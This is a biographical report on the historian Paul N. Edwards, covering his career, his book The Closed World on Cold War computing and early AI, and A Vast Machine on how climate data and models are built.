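# Paul N. Edwards: historian of computing, climate science and global risk

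## Who is Paul N. Edwards, and what has his career been?

Paul N. Edwards is an American historian of information technology. His two main books are *The Closed World* (1996), about computers and the Cold War, and *A Vast Machine* (2010), about how scientists came to know the global climate. He spent 19 years at the University of Michigan and taught at Stanford University during two separate periods. In the second, which ended when he retired in January 2026, he co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which studies dangers that could end human civilization.

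Edwards works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce science and technology, and how society and its technologies shape each other. The student journal that Stanford's STS programme supports, for example, covers the ethics of new technologies, the social effects of research and the public understanding of science, according to the Stanford STS Program's *Alumni Newsletter* (2025). Many STS scholars hold that scientific ideas are "socially constructed", meaning that people arrive at them through particular institutions, instruments and arguments. In Monea and Edwards's *An Archive for the Future* (2016), an interview by the media scholar Alexander Monea, Edwards recalled that in the early 1990s some colleagues took this as a kind of debunking, as if people had simply made the ideas up and science could have gone in quite a different direction. He thought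 this view was politically irresponsible and, in most cases, untrue.

The other word that runs through his work is infrastructure, by which he means the shared systems, standards, organisations and routine labour on which other activities depend, usually without anyone noticing. Edwards owes part of the idea to Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, who argued that large technical systems gather momentum, becoming hard to stop or redirect as more things connect to them. Hughes wrote mostly about inventors and entrepreneurs, but for Edwards maintenance is central. He described it to Monea as "a lot of grunt work by people who mostly aren't acknowledged". He gave the example of a new shipping container that is legal on American roads but slightly too wide for European ones, so that everyone who handles containers must work out how to adapt. The Holcim Foundation's *Paul N Edwards* also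 quotes him as saying that the "inertia of human habit forms an integral part of infrastructure".

### Education and the nuclear fears of the 1980s

Edwards went to college wanting to be an astrophysicist but, he told Monea, "got diverted into the humanities". He took a BA in Language and Mind at Wesleyan University in 1980, spent the following year at the Université de Paris VIII without taking a degree, and completed a PhD in History of Consciousness at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1988. (The dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2017.) His early interest in science proved useful. He says he often reads the beginning and end of a scientific paper and cannot really process the mathematics in the middle, but can tell what an argument between scientists is about. He does not consider himself competent to judge the science as a scientist would.

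History of Consciousness was an unusual degree programme. A few professors, among them a historian, a philosopher and a psychologist, set it up in 1966, in the Santa Cruz campus's first year. According to Simpson's (2013) *Guide to the History of Consciousness Board records*, it had no faculty of its own for over a decade, and its graduates had difficulty finding teaching jobs. The university recruited the historian Hayden White in 1978 to steady the programme, and under him it became, by the early 1980s, one of the American centres of new theory in the humanities and social sciences. Simpson took this history from the department's website and Wikipedia, so some of the praise may be the department's own. The University of California, Santa Cruz's current catalogue entry, *History of Consciousness*, emphasises "problems rather than disciplines".

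That freedom left Edwards with what he described to Monea as a packaging problem when he came out of graduate school: "What was I?" He wanted to write about the military, computers and climate change, and felt he had to take a political position on them. He began to ask what any such position was based on, and this led him away from pure theory and towards history, where he could tie each claim to evidence.

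The 1980s shaped his choice of subjects. In *A Vast Machine* (2011), a short essay for Rorotoko, a website about new books, Edwards called the decade "a very scary time" in which the risk of nuclear war was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, made the same comparison in a film by Retro Report. Edwards wrote his dissertation on the central role of computers on the American side of the Cold War, and it grew into *The Closed World*.

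Edwards came to his second subject, climate science, through nuclear winter. The theory holds that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would spread through the atmosphere and block sunlight, and that the resulting cold would ruin harvests far from any target. The astronomer Carl Sagan brought the idea to millions of Americans in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on October 30, 1983, according to Science Friday. Nobody could test the theory by experiment. Its forecasts came from climate models, computer programs that calculate how the atmosphere responds to a change, so the debate over nuclear strategy now included how far to trust a simulation. Edwards wrote that for a student of military computing, it "wasn't really a long step" from there to the use of computer models in the politics of climate change.

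He was looking back after about 25 years, and his move to climate research seems slower from his list of publications. In the 1980s he wrote about weapons and artificial intelligence. In *The Nation* in February 1985, he asked whether the "intelligent weapons" funded by the Pentagon's research agency were feasible, and in *Radical America* in 1986 he wrote about the politics of AI. Climate first appears in the record with a National Science Foundation fellowship in 1993–94, on atmospheric science and environmental politics. This still fits his statement that he was deep in climate research before he had finished *The Closed World*.

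### Cornell, Stanford and Michigan

Edwards held the following posts. The dates up to 2017 come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, and later dates come from university announcements and his Stanford profile.

| Years | Post | University |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | Visiting assistant professor, Science and Technology Studies | Cornell |
| 1992–94 | Visiting assistant professor, STS and Computer Science | Stanford |
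| 1994–97 | Lecturer, STS and Computer Science | Stanford |
| Autumn 1997 | Visiting assistant professor, School of Information and Residential College | Michigan |
| 1997–98 | Senior research scholar, STS | Stanford |
| 1999–2010 | Associate professor, School of Information | Michigan |
| 2010–18 | Professor of Information and of History | Michigan |
| 2017–26 | William J. Perry Fellow and senior research scholar, Center for International Security and Cooperation | Stanford |
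| By June 2020 to January 2026 | Director, Program in Science, Technology and Society | Stanford |

Edwards held only visiting, teaching and research posts in the eleven years between his doctorate and his associate professorship at Michigan. At Stanford he taught in the computer science department, which was unusual for a historian, as well as in STS, and from 1995 to 1997 he directed an Information Technology and Society Project that built an online library on the recent history of high technology.

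Michigan hired him in 1999 jointly for its School of Information and its Residential College, a small liberal arts college inside the university. A year later he became founding director of the university's STS programme, and in 2004 he moved to the School of Information full-time, according to the school's *Paul Edwards announces retirement* (2018). He directed the STS programme in 2000–03, 2005–06 and 2010–12. Michigan promoted him to professor in 2010, the year *A Vast Machine* appeared. He wrote in the Rorotoko essay that the book had taken "much, much more time" than he expected.

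Edwards's work on South Africa may explain part of the delay. In 2003 he won two major fellowships, a Guggenheim Fellowship for 2003–04 and a Carnegie Scholars Award for 2003–05. Both paid for a study of the "technopolitics" of information systems in South Africa, meaning how people there used technology to pursue political ends during and after apartheid. He spent 2003–04 as a visiting scholar in Durban. The research led to articles on technology's role in the anti-apartheid movement and, with the historian Gabrielle Hecht, on the technopolitics of apartheid itself, but it had not produced a book by 2017. He also held visiting posts in Melbourne, Eindhoven, Oslo and Paris.

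The University of Michigan's *Report of Faculty Retirement* (2018) dates his formal departure from the faculty to May 31, 2018. He kept the title of professor emeritus in both Information and History. By then he had been at Stanford for most of a year, and he joked to UMSI that he would probably stay there "until I retire permanently sometime next century".

### The Perry fellowship and the return to Stanford

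In the summer of 2017, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) appointed Edwards as William J. Perry Fellow in International Security and Hecht, with whom he had taught since 1992, as a professor of nuclear security. CISAC is a research centre where scientists, engineers and social scientists work on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and similar problems.

Perry, a mathematician by training who had led electronics companies, co-directed the centre from 1988 to 1993 and later served as US secretary of defense under President Clinton. CISAC endowed the first fellowship in his name with $1 million in private donations and announced it at a dinner for his 80th birthday. The fellowships were originally meant for visitors who were finishing a doctorate or had just finished one, and who would spend a year on research useful to policymakers. John Hennessy, then Stanford's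 president, called them a training ground for future leaders. Edwards, however, had held his doctorate for 29 years and was a full professor elsewhere, and he stayed at the centre for more than eight years. By 2017 CISAC was evidently using Perry's name for a senior appointment as well.

In the new post, he returned to the fears of his student days. He planned a project with Perry himself and the political scientist Scott Sagan on whether starting a nuclear war is legal, given that modern climate models show it would harm countries that take no part in it. He also began to co-teach a course on averting human extinction, and his work at SERI later grew out of that course.

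Edwards was STS director and senior research scholar at Stanford until January 2026, but his titles there are easy to get wrong because old web pages survive. His *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2017 lists the Perry fellowship and no STS directorship. *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, a Stanford News article of June 2020, lists him as director of the STS programme and senior research scholar. Stanford University's profile page *Paul Edwards* still lists him as both STS director and Perry Fellow, although it mentions a climate report of August 2021. That report was part of the Sixth Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Edwards was one of its 234 lead authors on the physical science from 2018 to 2021. An April 2025 CISAC piece about him used only the titles of senior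 research scholar and STS director.

Alongside these jobs he edited a book series for MIT Press, *Infrastructures*, with Janet Vertesi of Princeton.

### The Bernal Prize

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States, elected Edwards a fellow in early 2022. It recognized his work on the history of environmental security and information infrastructures, and his public contributions to the understanding of climate change, according to the citation in the Stanford STS Program's *Alumni Newsletter* (2022).

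In April 2025, the Society for Social Studies of Science gave Edwards the John Desmond Bernal Prize, its highest award, for a career's contribution to science and technology studies (STS). CISAC's *Dr. Paul Edwards Awarded 2025 J.D. Bernal Prize* (2025) lists Bruno Latour and Donna Haraway among earlier winners. The society gave a second 2025 prize to the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing.

A committee of five chose the winners. The Society for Social Studies of Science's *Bernal Prize 2025* (2025) honours Edwards mainly because his studies of scientific infrastructures and large data systems have "transformed our understanding of climate science and the Anthropocene" (a name for the present age, in which human activity alters the Earth as a whole). It credits *The Closed World* with showing how computers, Cold War strategy and the sciences of the mind shaped one another, and describes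 *A Vast Machine* as a wide-ranging history of climate data. It also praises his teaching and mentorship, and notes the STS programme he founded at Michigan and the "flourishing" one he directed at Stanford. It calls his work a model for how critical inquiry "might transform governance and policy", but does not claim that any government has yet changed course because of it.

In his acceptance statement, Edwards thanked Latour, Haraway and others, then accused a "reckless, lawless administration" in Washington of crippling American science. He told his fellow STS scholars that, after decades of exposing injustice and error in scientific institutions, they now had to defend those institutions in public. "STS critique and questioning are not a game," he wrote. Nine years earlier, when much less was at stake, he had made the same complaint to Monea about colleagues who enjoyed debunking.

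### Retirement in January 2026

Stanford's STS programme announced Edwards's departure in *The Wire* on November 5, 2025, thanking him for his leadership but giving no reason for his leaving. Thomas Mullaney, a historian of technology and of China, took over as director in January. Edwards has since written in his Stanford University profile that he retired "to escape rising fascism in the USA".

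The November announcement also named his next position, Distinguished Professor at the Wits Institute for Social and Economic Research (WISER), part of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. WISER's staff list does not include him, so for now this report relies on Stanford's announcement for the appointment. The move would be a natural one, because in about 2017 Edwards was already planning a study of the technopolitics of apartheid with Hecht and Keith Breckenridge, who is listed as WISER's deputy director.

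## What did he argue about computers, artificial intelligence and the Cold War?

Edwards wrote about military AI more than a decade before *The Closed World* came out. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a space-based shield against nuclear missiles that would have needed the most advanced computers and software ever built. That autumn the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a related programme in advanced computing and AI, which included controversial proposals for autonomous weapons. Edwards's 1985 article in *The Nation* was subtitled "DARPA's Billion-Dollar Bet". In other pieces from those years, he looked further back. His CV lists a 1985 working paper on computers, psychology and the Second World War, a 1987 chapter on the history of computers in weapons, and a 1988 article already titled "The Closed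 World".

In the book, Edwards argues that the Cold War shaped computers, through money and the jobs the military wanted done, and that computers in turn let American leaders imagine they could manage a worldwide conflict from a few control rooms. In a passage quoted in *Issue #41* of the newsletter NetFuture (Talbott, 1997), he writes that Cold War politics "became embedded in the machines". He adds that nobody can make sense of computers as tools without also following their history as metaphors.

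### The closed world

Edwards borrowed his title from literary criticism. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), an essay that condenses much of the book, he credits the phrase to Sherman Hawkins, who used it for Shakespeare plays like *Hamlet* that are set in one bounded place, such as a castle or a walled city, where people struggle to get in or out. The alternative is the "green world", the critic Northrop Frye's term for the forests and meadows of plays like *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where law and calculation lose their power.

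Edwards uses "closed world" to describe a political picture of the world after 1945, in which events everywhere were part of a single struggle between capitalism and communism. His term "closed-world discourse" covers the machines that sustained this picture as well as the language, beliefs and policies.

In *Eindämmung* (2012), a short German version of the argument, Edwards traces three enclosures to President Truman's 1947 promise to support anti-communist forces everywhere. American policy aimed to seal off the communist countries, and it also had to put a protective wall around the capitalist ones. The third enclosure was the whole planet, which had become a single closed scene where a war in Korea and a suspected communist in Hollywood counted as parts of the same fight.

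Nuclear weapons reinforced what Edwards calls the "closed world" of the Cold War. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, in 1949, victory in a nuclear war would have been worthless, and nobody could rehearse one. Planners had to rely on games, statistics and computer models, and Edwards argues that these simulations came to matter more than the weapons, which nobody could use. Computer screens looked the same in an exercise as they would in a war. He also warns that long calculations made results seem certain even when they rested on uncertain assumptions.

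### Who paid for computers, and who wanted them

Edwards relies on budget estimates by the economist Kenneth Flamm for the first step of the argument. In 1950 the federal government spent between $15 million and $20 million on computer research, while industry spent less than $5 million. From 1949 to 1959 IBM, General Electric and four other big manufacturers got an average of 59% of their research funding from the government, most of it from military budgets. The figures are rough because budgets then had no heading for computing. Even company money often depended on military orders. IBM developed its first production computer, the 701, at its own expense, but only after 18 Defense Department customers had sent letters of intent, according to passages from the book read aloud in The Cache Flush's podcast episode *The Closed World* (2023).

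Edwards found that civilians proposed military uses for computers more often than officers did. He does not portray generals as giving orders to engineers, since funding alone does not prove control. He also rejects the simple explanation that the armed forces bought computers because they needed them, and says that explaining the early spending by a usefulness that computers proved only later "writes history backwards". Nearly every computer built before 1952 was a prototype, and engineers still disagreed about what the machines were for.

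### SAGE

His main example is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which began as a flight simulator. In 1944 the US Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a simulator that could imitate any aeroplane. Two years later the engineer in charge, Jay Forrester, decided to run it with a digital computer, Whirlwind. Other digital computers of the time were used for long scientific calculations, where it did not much matter when the answer came. A simulator has to respond to the pilot at once, so Whirlwind had to work in real time.

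Whirlwind cost about $5 million when most computer projects cost between $100,000 and $500,000, Edwards said in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public lecture he shared with the SAGE veterans Earnest and Wong. By 1948 the Navy was losing interest. Forrester's group responded with a 15-year, $2 billion plan to use computers in nearly every kind of military work, from missile guidance to logistics. Then the Soviet bomb set off something close to panic. The Air Force gave George Valley, an MIT professor, the job of finding an air defence, and early in 1950 he heard about the struggling Whirlwind and rescued it. Edwards calls what followed "mutual orientation", in which the engineers taught the Air Force what computers could do and the Air Force's money directed the engineers towards air defence.

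The Air Force's commanders had not wanted an air defence. Their secret doctrine was "prompt use", under which American bombers would strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. They also doubted that any defence could work. The defenders in the Battle of Britain had the best record in air warfare, and they shot down about 10% of the attacking planes. Half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would have been a catastrophe. But the public wanted protection. At the peak of one programme, 305,000 volunteers watched the sky with binoculars from 8,000 posts. They reported birds and civilian aircraft as Soviet bombers, and commanders ignored them. Edwards thinks the programme's real purpose was public relations.

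SAGE automated this watching. Radar stations sent their readings to a windowless four-storey concrete blockhouse in each sector, where a computer, with a second one as backup, tracked every aircraft and displayed it on a map. Operators decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to attack. The computer then calculated a course to intercept the intruder and sent it to a fighter, which followed it automatically unless the pilot took over. The first sector opened in 1958 and all 23 were running by 1961. Edwards puts the cost at between $4 billion and $12 billion.

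Much of SAGE's engineering succeeded. Each computer had about 58,000 vacuum tubes, which burned out often in other machines, yet SAGE's computers were down for only one to ten hours a year. Edwards believes the system probably would not have worked as a defence. An enemy could easily have jammed it, and he says that many of the tests "were fudged". By 1961 intercontinental missiles had made it obsolete, and its control centres would have been among the first targets.

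In the lecture, he gave no details of the fudging. But Les Earnest, who had worked on SAGE's weapons at MIT, shared his view of the result, calling it "a marvelous technological solution to the wrong problem". Earnest also recalled a review of the Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile that SAGE controlled. His colleagues found that if operators sent the missiles test commands and then switched from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, they would all rise and fire. Boeing quickly fixed the fault. Jim Wong, who had worked on the software, was prouder of the system and thought some of it was still state of the art 40 years later.

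Edwards also points out that the Air Force put most of SAGE's control centres above ground on the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, although hardened underground bunkers would have been safer. He argues that the only possible strategic conclusion is that the bomber force did not need SAGE's warning because it planned to attack first. Cost or convenience might also explain the choice, but the doctrine of prompt use makes his reading plausible.

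Although SAGE was militarily weak, it succeeded in other ways. IBM earned about $500 million from it in the 1950s and gained expertise that helped it dominate the world market in the next decade. The Air Force, which had resisted computers, became their leading advocate in the armed forces. Most important for Edwards, SAGE worked "as ideology". It gave Americans the impression of an active defence and encouraged a lasting belief that technology could solve the problem of nuclear war. Edwards told the 1998 audience that Star Wars was "just SAGE all over again, with a different set of weapons". He counts at least 25 later command systems modelled on SAGE. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a Harvard dissertation by Volmar (2018), likewise traces most of nearly two dozen Air Force systems to it.

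### The electronic battlefield in Vietnam

*The Closed World* opens in 1968 at a control centre in Thailand, then the largest building in Southeast Asia. From there the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, an attempt to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle supply route through Laos to the communist forces in South Vietnam. Thousands of sensors along the trail, disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings, could detect engine noise, body heat and the smell of urine. A signal appeared in the control room as a white "worm" moving across a map. Computers calculated its speed and direction, the centre radioed a map square to jets overhead, and the jets' own computers steered them to it. The central computers could also release the bombs. The whole process normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

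The Air Force claimed to have destroyed over 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate report pointed out that the previous year's claims far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Daytime flights rarely found the wrecks. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine, and moved their supplies while the bombs fell on empty jungle. Igloo White cost nearly $1 billion a year between 1967 and 1972. The United States lost 300 to 400 aircraft, and the operation turned 13,000 civilians into refugees.

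In 1972 the communists launched a large tank and artillery offensive inside South Vietnam, using the kind of heavy equipment that the bombing should have stopped. The offensive is evidence of how much equipment got through, but not of how much the bombing stopped. Edwards cites two earlier books on the war for his account, one by Paul Dickson and one by James Gibson.

Edwards is interested in why the operation looked like a success to the people running it. The soldiers in the air-conditioned control room had maps, grids and statistics, and by those measures they were winning. The system did not account for the decoys or the empty jungle. Edwards sees Igloo White as the American approach to Vietnam in miniature. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and his assistants chose targets from Washington and even specified the weather conditions for raids. When a White House aide told McNamara that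 the war was doomed, he reportedly asked for data to put in the computer and added, "Don't give me your poetry."

The idea survived the failure. General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, looked forward to an army "built into and around an integrated area control system". Edwards sees this as a dream of bloodless victory by remote control, and he thinks practical military needs cannot explain it.

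### The mind as a machine

In the second half of the book, Edwards turns to the people inside these systems. He draws on the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Edwards considers this less famous prediction more profound, and clearly right.

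He calls the resulting way of speaking "cyborg discourse" (a cyborg is part organism and part machine). The term covers the theories, stories and habits of speech that treat computers as minds and minds as computers. It concerns how computers change people's understanding of themselves, whereas closed-world discourse concerns what computers can analyse and control.

Edwards traces part of the analogy to weapons. Wartime anti-aircraft guns and radio circuits included human operators, and engineers needed to know how those operators performed to make the whole system work. Psychologists therefore began to measure operators as components. Edwards told Monea that he discovered this history by following citations back from recent publications, where he repeatedly found the psychologist George Miller and the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard.

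The laboratory studied how well people could hear and speak through the noise of military machines. Its researchers treated the speaker, the radio and the listener as one channel and tried to find out how much of a message got through. After the war, Miller and others carried this approach into cognitive psychology, which describes perception, memory and thought as ways of handling information. Edwards calls the later theories "device-independent" because they apply equally well to a brain or a computer.

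Early AI researchers tried to build such a mind without the person. For over two decades their field had almost no commercial use, and it received as much as 80% of its annual funding from ARPA (now DARPA). Many of their programs ran in "microworlds", small artificial settings in which the programmer had fixed every object and rule. Edwards uses microworlds to connect the two halves of the book, writing that AI "constructed minds as miniature closed worlds". The funding is solid evidence of a military connection, but the resemblance between a microworld and a war room is only an analogy. Chess is also a closed world of fixed rules, and it is much older than the Cold War.

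Edwards also discusses cyborgs in science fiction. His clearest case is *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer starts a nuclear war and then sends a killer cyborg back in time. Almost all the action takes place indoors, in vehicles or on city streets at night, until the heroine drives away towards the mountains, the last green world. He takes such films seriously as history because real military computers made their stories believable, and the stories in turn helped people to understand the computers.

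### How readers received the book

The book won an honourable mention for the Society for Social Studies of Science's Rachel Carson Prize in 1998. Jon Guice, in a notice for Westwick's *Selected Bibliography* (1997), welcomed it as a counterpoint to histories of computing, nearly all of which were "internalist", explaining machines by ideas and events within the field. The trade publication Tech Monitor recommended it to people in the computer business for a glimpse of military spending, "the real reason we're all making a living these days". A 2016 course at MIT still assigned the chapter on that spending, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

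Talbott thought Edwards had succeeded where few others had tried, despite his fondness for the word "discourse". But Talbott doubted that the closed world began with the Cold War. He argued that mathematics and logic had become self-contained, abstract worlds well before SAGE, and that people had long been used to seeing their surroundings through such abstractions. If he is right, military computing strengthened an existing habit of mind.

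Eric Weiss reviewed the book for the journal *Minds and Machines* in *Paul N. Edwards, The Closed World* (1998). He cited Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a history of America's nuclear strategists, and Frye's book on Shakespearean comedy, so he evidently discussed both the military history and the literary scheme. Edwards replied in the same journal with *Bark Worse Than Bite* (1998), a title that suggests he found the review harsher in tone than in substance. He cited "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper by J. C. R. Licklider, whose career connected the book's two halves unusually directly because he had worked at the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory and later ran ARPA's computing office.

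### Drones and the National Security Agency

In 2016 Monea asked whether the book still applied. Edwards replied that the Obama administration's drone campaign was "just the latest manifestation of that same worldview". The campaign combined global satellite surveillance with computer control of remote weapons, and in his view "it was all there in SAGE in the 1950s". He had given talks on the parallel soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when, as he saw it, the United States turned the old system on new enemies. He admitted that terrorism, which is local and individual, fits the pattern less well than the rivalry with China, which involves cyberwarfare and espionage.

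Edwards also said that the book did not really cover the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and that he had not known much about the agency at the time. After Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 about the scale of the NSA's surveillance, he thought that someone could investigate it along the same lines, as another "fantasy of global control". That historian would have to give a different account of the money, though, because Edwards said that the military once led the industries that made such equipment but now relies on private companies to develop almost everything it uses.

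## How did he explain climate science, and who studied infrastructure with him?

Edwards's second major book, *A Vast Machine* (2010), is about another global network of instruments and computers, but this time he thinks the results deserve trust. He wrote it to answer a common complaint that global warming is all model predictions and that sensible people should wait for real data. In April 2009 the physicist Freeman Dyson told an interviewer that climate researchers overestimate their models and "forget they are only models". Edwards answers in the book's introduction that "without models, there are no data". A thermometer gives the temperature of one place at one moment. Turning millions of such readings into a temperature for the whole Earth requires models, in the form of calculations that adjust, compare and combine them.

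Models depend on data just as much. A simulated climate is only a theory until somebody compares it with the real one, and Edwards points out that simulations already contain many measurements, which tie them to the real atmosphere. He distinguishes three kinds of model. Data models correct and combine instrument readings. Simulation models use physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere behaves, and can show what happens if, say, carbon dioxide doubles. Reanalysis models combine the two, running a simulation of past weather and repeatedly adjusting it towards the recorded measurements.

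### From thermometers to a global record

Edwards defines climate as the history of weather, so a climate record has to start with weather stations. Scattered readings survive from the seventeenth century and systematic ones from the 1850s, but good records of the air above the ground began only in the 1950s. National weather services shared their readings by telegraph, post, shortwave radio, fax and eventually computer networks. In his essay for Rorotoko, Edwards called this patchwork a "colossal kluge". He calls this first stage "making global data". The second stage, which he considers harder, is "making data global", which means turning these unlike measurements into one consistent picture of the planet.

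It is harder partly because most of the readings come from people who collected them for another purpose. Weather forecasters need data quickly. Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues (2011) point out in *Science friction* that week-old data are of little use for tomorrow's forecast, so until recent decades forecasters put little effort into storing and cataloguing them. Climatologists want the same readings decades later, and need them to be comparable. By then the station may have moved, changed thermometers, closed for a few years or ended up in another country.

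In an invented example, a weather station in a town centre records an average of 12.0°C in the 1950s. In 1960 the weather service moves it to an airfield outside the town, where it averages 11.5°C over the next decade. The raw record shows a cooling of 0.5°C. But the observers ran thermometers at both sites for a year and found the airfield 0.8°C cooler. A climatologist therefore subtracts 0.8°C from the town readings, which lowers the 1950s average to 11.2°C, so the corrected record shows a warming of 0.3°C. If nearby stations that did not move also warmed by about 0.3°C, the correction is probably sound.

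Even this small calculation is a model, because it assumes that the difference between the two sites in one year also held for the previous ten. Often nobody ran the two thermometers side by side, so the climatologist has to estimate the 0.8°C from neighbouring stations. The corrected station can then no longer serve as an independent check on them.

The climatologist also has to find out that the station moved. Edwards describes researchers searching the history of their data and finding changed instruments, misapplied standards and faked logbooks. The paperwork is often missing. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which coordinates national weather services, publishes manuals for observers, but libraries routinely throw away the old editions when new ones arrive. When Edwards was writing, even the WMO's library in Geneva no longer had some of its publications. Scientists recovered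 old editions of one of these, Publication 47, and used them to reconstruct weather records from ships. Edwards calls this work "infrastructural inversion", in which scientists turn the observing system upside down and examine its parts, sometimes one reading at a time.

Large parts of the world had hardly any weather stations, especially the oceans and the polar regions. Computer forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid, and the program crashes unless every point has a value. Forecasters at first filled the empty points by hand or used the normal value for the season. Then they found that the output of the previous forecast often worked better. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains this step in *Models all the way down* (2011), her review of the book, and notes that a substantial portion of the "data" going into the models was by then the product of other models. By the 1980s, such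 systems routinely produced complete data for the whole Earth, and climate scientists began to study those data as the best available picture of how the atmosphere circulates.

Forecasters still work this way. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, combines tens of millions of observations with its global model every six hours. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI forecasting system into regular use. Dance (2025) writes that it beats the best physics-based models on several measures and runs much faster. It too has to start from an estimate of the present atmosphere that blends observations with a model.

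Old forecasts make a poor climate record because forecasters kept improving their models, and each improvement could look like a change in the weather. In the late 1980s scientists began running all the original observations through a single modern model, a method called reanalysis. It gives uniform data for the whole planet at every altitude, which instruments alone have never done, but where observations are sparse the result depends heavily on the model.

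Satellites cover the whole planet, but their data have the same problem. Most of their instruments measure radiation at the top of the atmosphere, from which scientists have to calculate the temperature and humidity below. A fierce dispute arose over how to do this for the lower atmosphere.

### Data friction

Edwards calls the difficulty of moving data "data friction". Whenever data pass from one person, organisation, machine or format to another, the transfer takes time and attention, and some of the data may get garbled, misread or lost. He compares the quarrels this causes to the heat produced by friction in a machine.

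In *Science friction*, Edwards and colleagues examined the usual remedy, better "metadata", meaning descriptions of what a dataset contains and how it was collected. They interviewed and observed people in several large environmental science projects and found that describing data caused friction of its own. Some interviewees estimated that filling in the questionnaire for a single run of a climate model took up to two full days, and the project had hundreds of runs. Researchers got little credit for this work, which mostly helped people they would never meet. They often managed with incomplete descriptions, improvised in conversation with whoever needed the data. The team concluded that formal catalogues are useful but usually need such conversations as well.

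Other scholars have taken up the idea. Borgman and colleagues (2020) describe 20 years of research that built on Edwards's account of making global data. The research covered scientists' data practices in fields from seismology to astronomy. *The politics of data friction* extends the term beyond science and calls such frictions "deeply political" because the people whose decisions create them have very unequal power.

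The quarrels in climate science became public in November 2009, when someone stole emails and data from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Much of the uproar, which the press called "Climategate", was about how the unit had adjusted old temperature records. Many outsiders thought the adjustments looked like tampering, but climatologists considered them ordinary work, of the kind the airfield station requires.

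### Can the findings be trusted?

Edwards accepts that the climate record will never be final. New corrections keep producing slightly different versions of the past, an effect he calls "shimmering", but the versions cluster around the same trend, which when he wrote was a warming of about 0.75°C since 1900. He compares climatologists to historians, who keep finding new documents about the French Revolution and arguing over the old ones without concluding that it did not happen. He told Rorotoko that constant revision does not mean that "we don't know anything". He allows that someone might still produce a record in which the planet had not warmed, but calls the chances "vanishingly small".

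Agreement among many versions is good evidence only if they don't all share a mistake. Edwards answers that the consensus rests on many lines of evidence from partly or wholly independent fields. But his book follows only two of them in detail: the atmospheric models and the temperature record.

Oreskes, whom Edwards counts among the handful of historians working on climate science, pressed him on this point. She called the book a "game-changer" and accepted that all climate data pass through models, but she thought he had left out the obvious next question of how to tell reliable modelled data from unreliable. Her example was ice from Vostok in Antarctica. Scientists measure the oxygen isotopes in a layer of old ice to work out how warm it was when the ice formed. Strictly speaking that is a model, but Oreskes trusts it more than a simulation of future temperatures. She added that computer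 models had done badly in other fields, as the recent financial crisis had shown. She believed climate knowledge was more secure than it sounds if models are all anyone has.

She has a point. "Everything is a model" is a good reply to people who want to wait for pure data, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to trust a particular number. The invented station shows that reliability can vary widely. A correction that observers measured with two thermometers deserves more confidence than one estimated from neighbouring stations, and either deserves more than a projection for the end of the century.

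Sceptics make the more specific charge that modellers tune the simulations, adjusting the settings until they reproduce the known temperature changes of the twentieth century, even if the physics stops making sense. Edwards replied in his interview with Monea that the models are "too complicated for undisciplined tweaking to work that way". He also described the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which sets standard tests for every model that contributes to the IPCC's reports. Earlier modellers shared one benchmark, the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Under CMIP, modellers start with the climate of about 1900, add greenhouse gases in the amounts people emitted, and compare the result with what happened. They also check whether big volcanic eruptions show up, whether the poles and the lower latitudes warm in the right proportion, and whether the monsoons appear.

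Complexity by itself is a weak defence of a model, since a model with more settings can be made to fit the data in more ways. The variety of the tests is a better defence, because settings chosen to match the average temperature of the twentieth century will not automatically produce a realistic monsoon. Still, models can pass the same tests and disagree about the future. When Edwards wrote the book, the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2 to 4.5°C of warming, and he conceded that there was "still a lot wrong" with climate models.

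The book won the Computer History Museum Prize in 2011, the American Meteorological Society's Louis J. Battan Author's Award in 2013 and a prize from atmospheric science librarians. *The Economist* named it one of its books of the year for 2010. The climate scientist Richard Somerville, in a review for *Science* quoted on the book's website, was amazed that Edwards had explained the models without mathematics. Edwards's "deepest regret" was that the history focuses too much on the United States and too little on Swedish, British, German, Japanese and Soviet work.

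### Partners in the study of infrastructure

*A Vast Machine* also gave other scholars the term "knowledge infrastructures", which Edwards defines as "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions" that produce, share and maintain knowledge of some part of the world. In *Sustaining knowledge and governing its infrastructure in the digital age*, Mounier and Dumas Primbault credit the book with opening a new field of research under that name. But Edwards had already been developing the ideas behind it with other people for some years.

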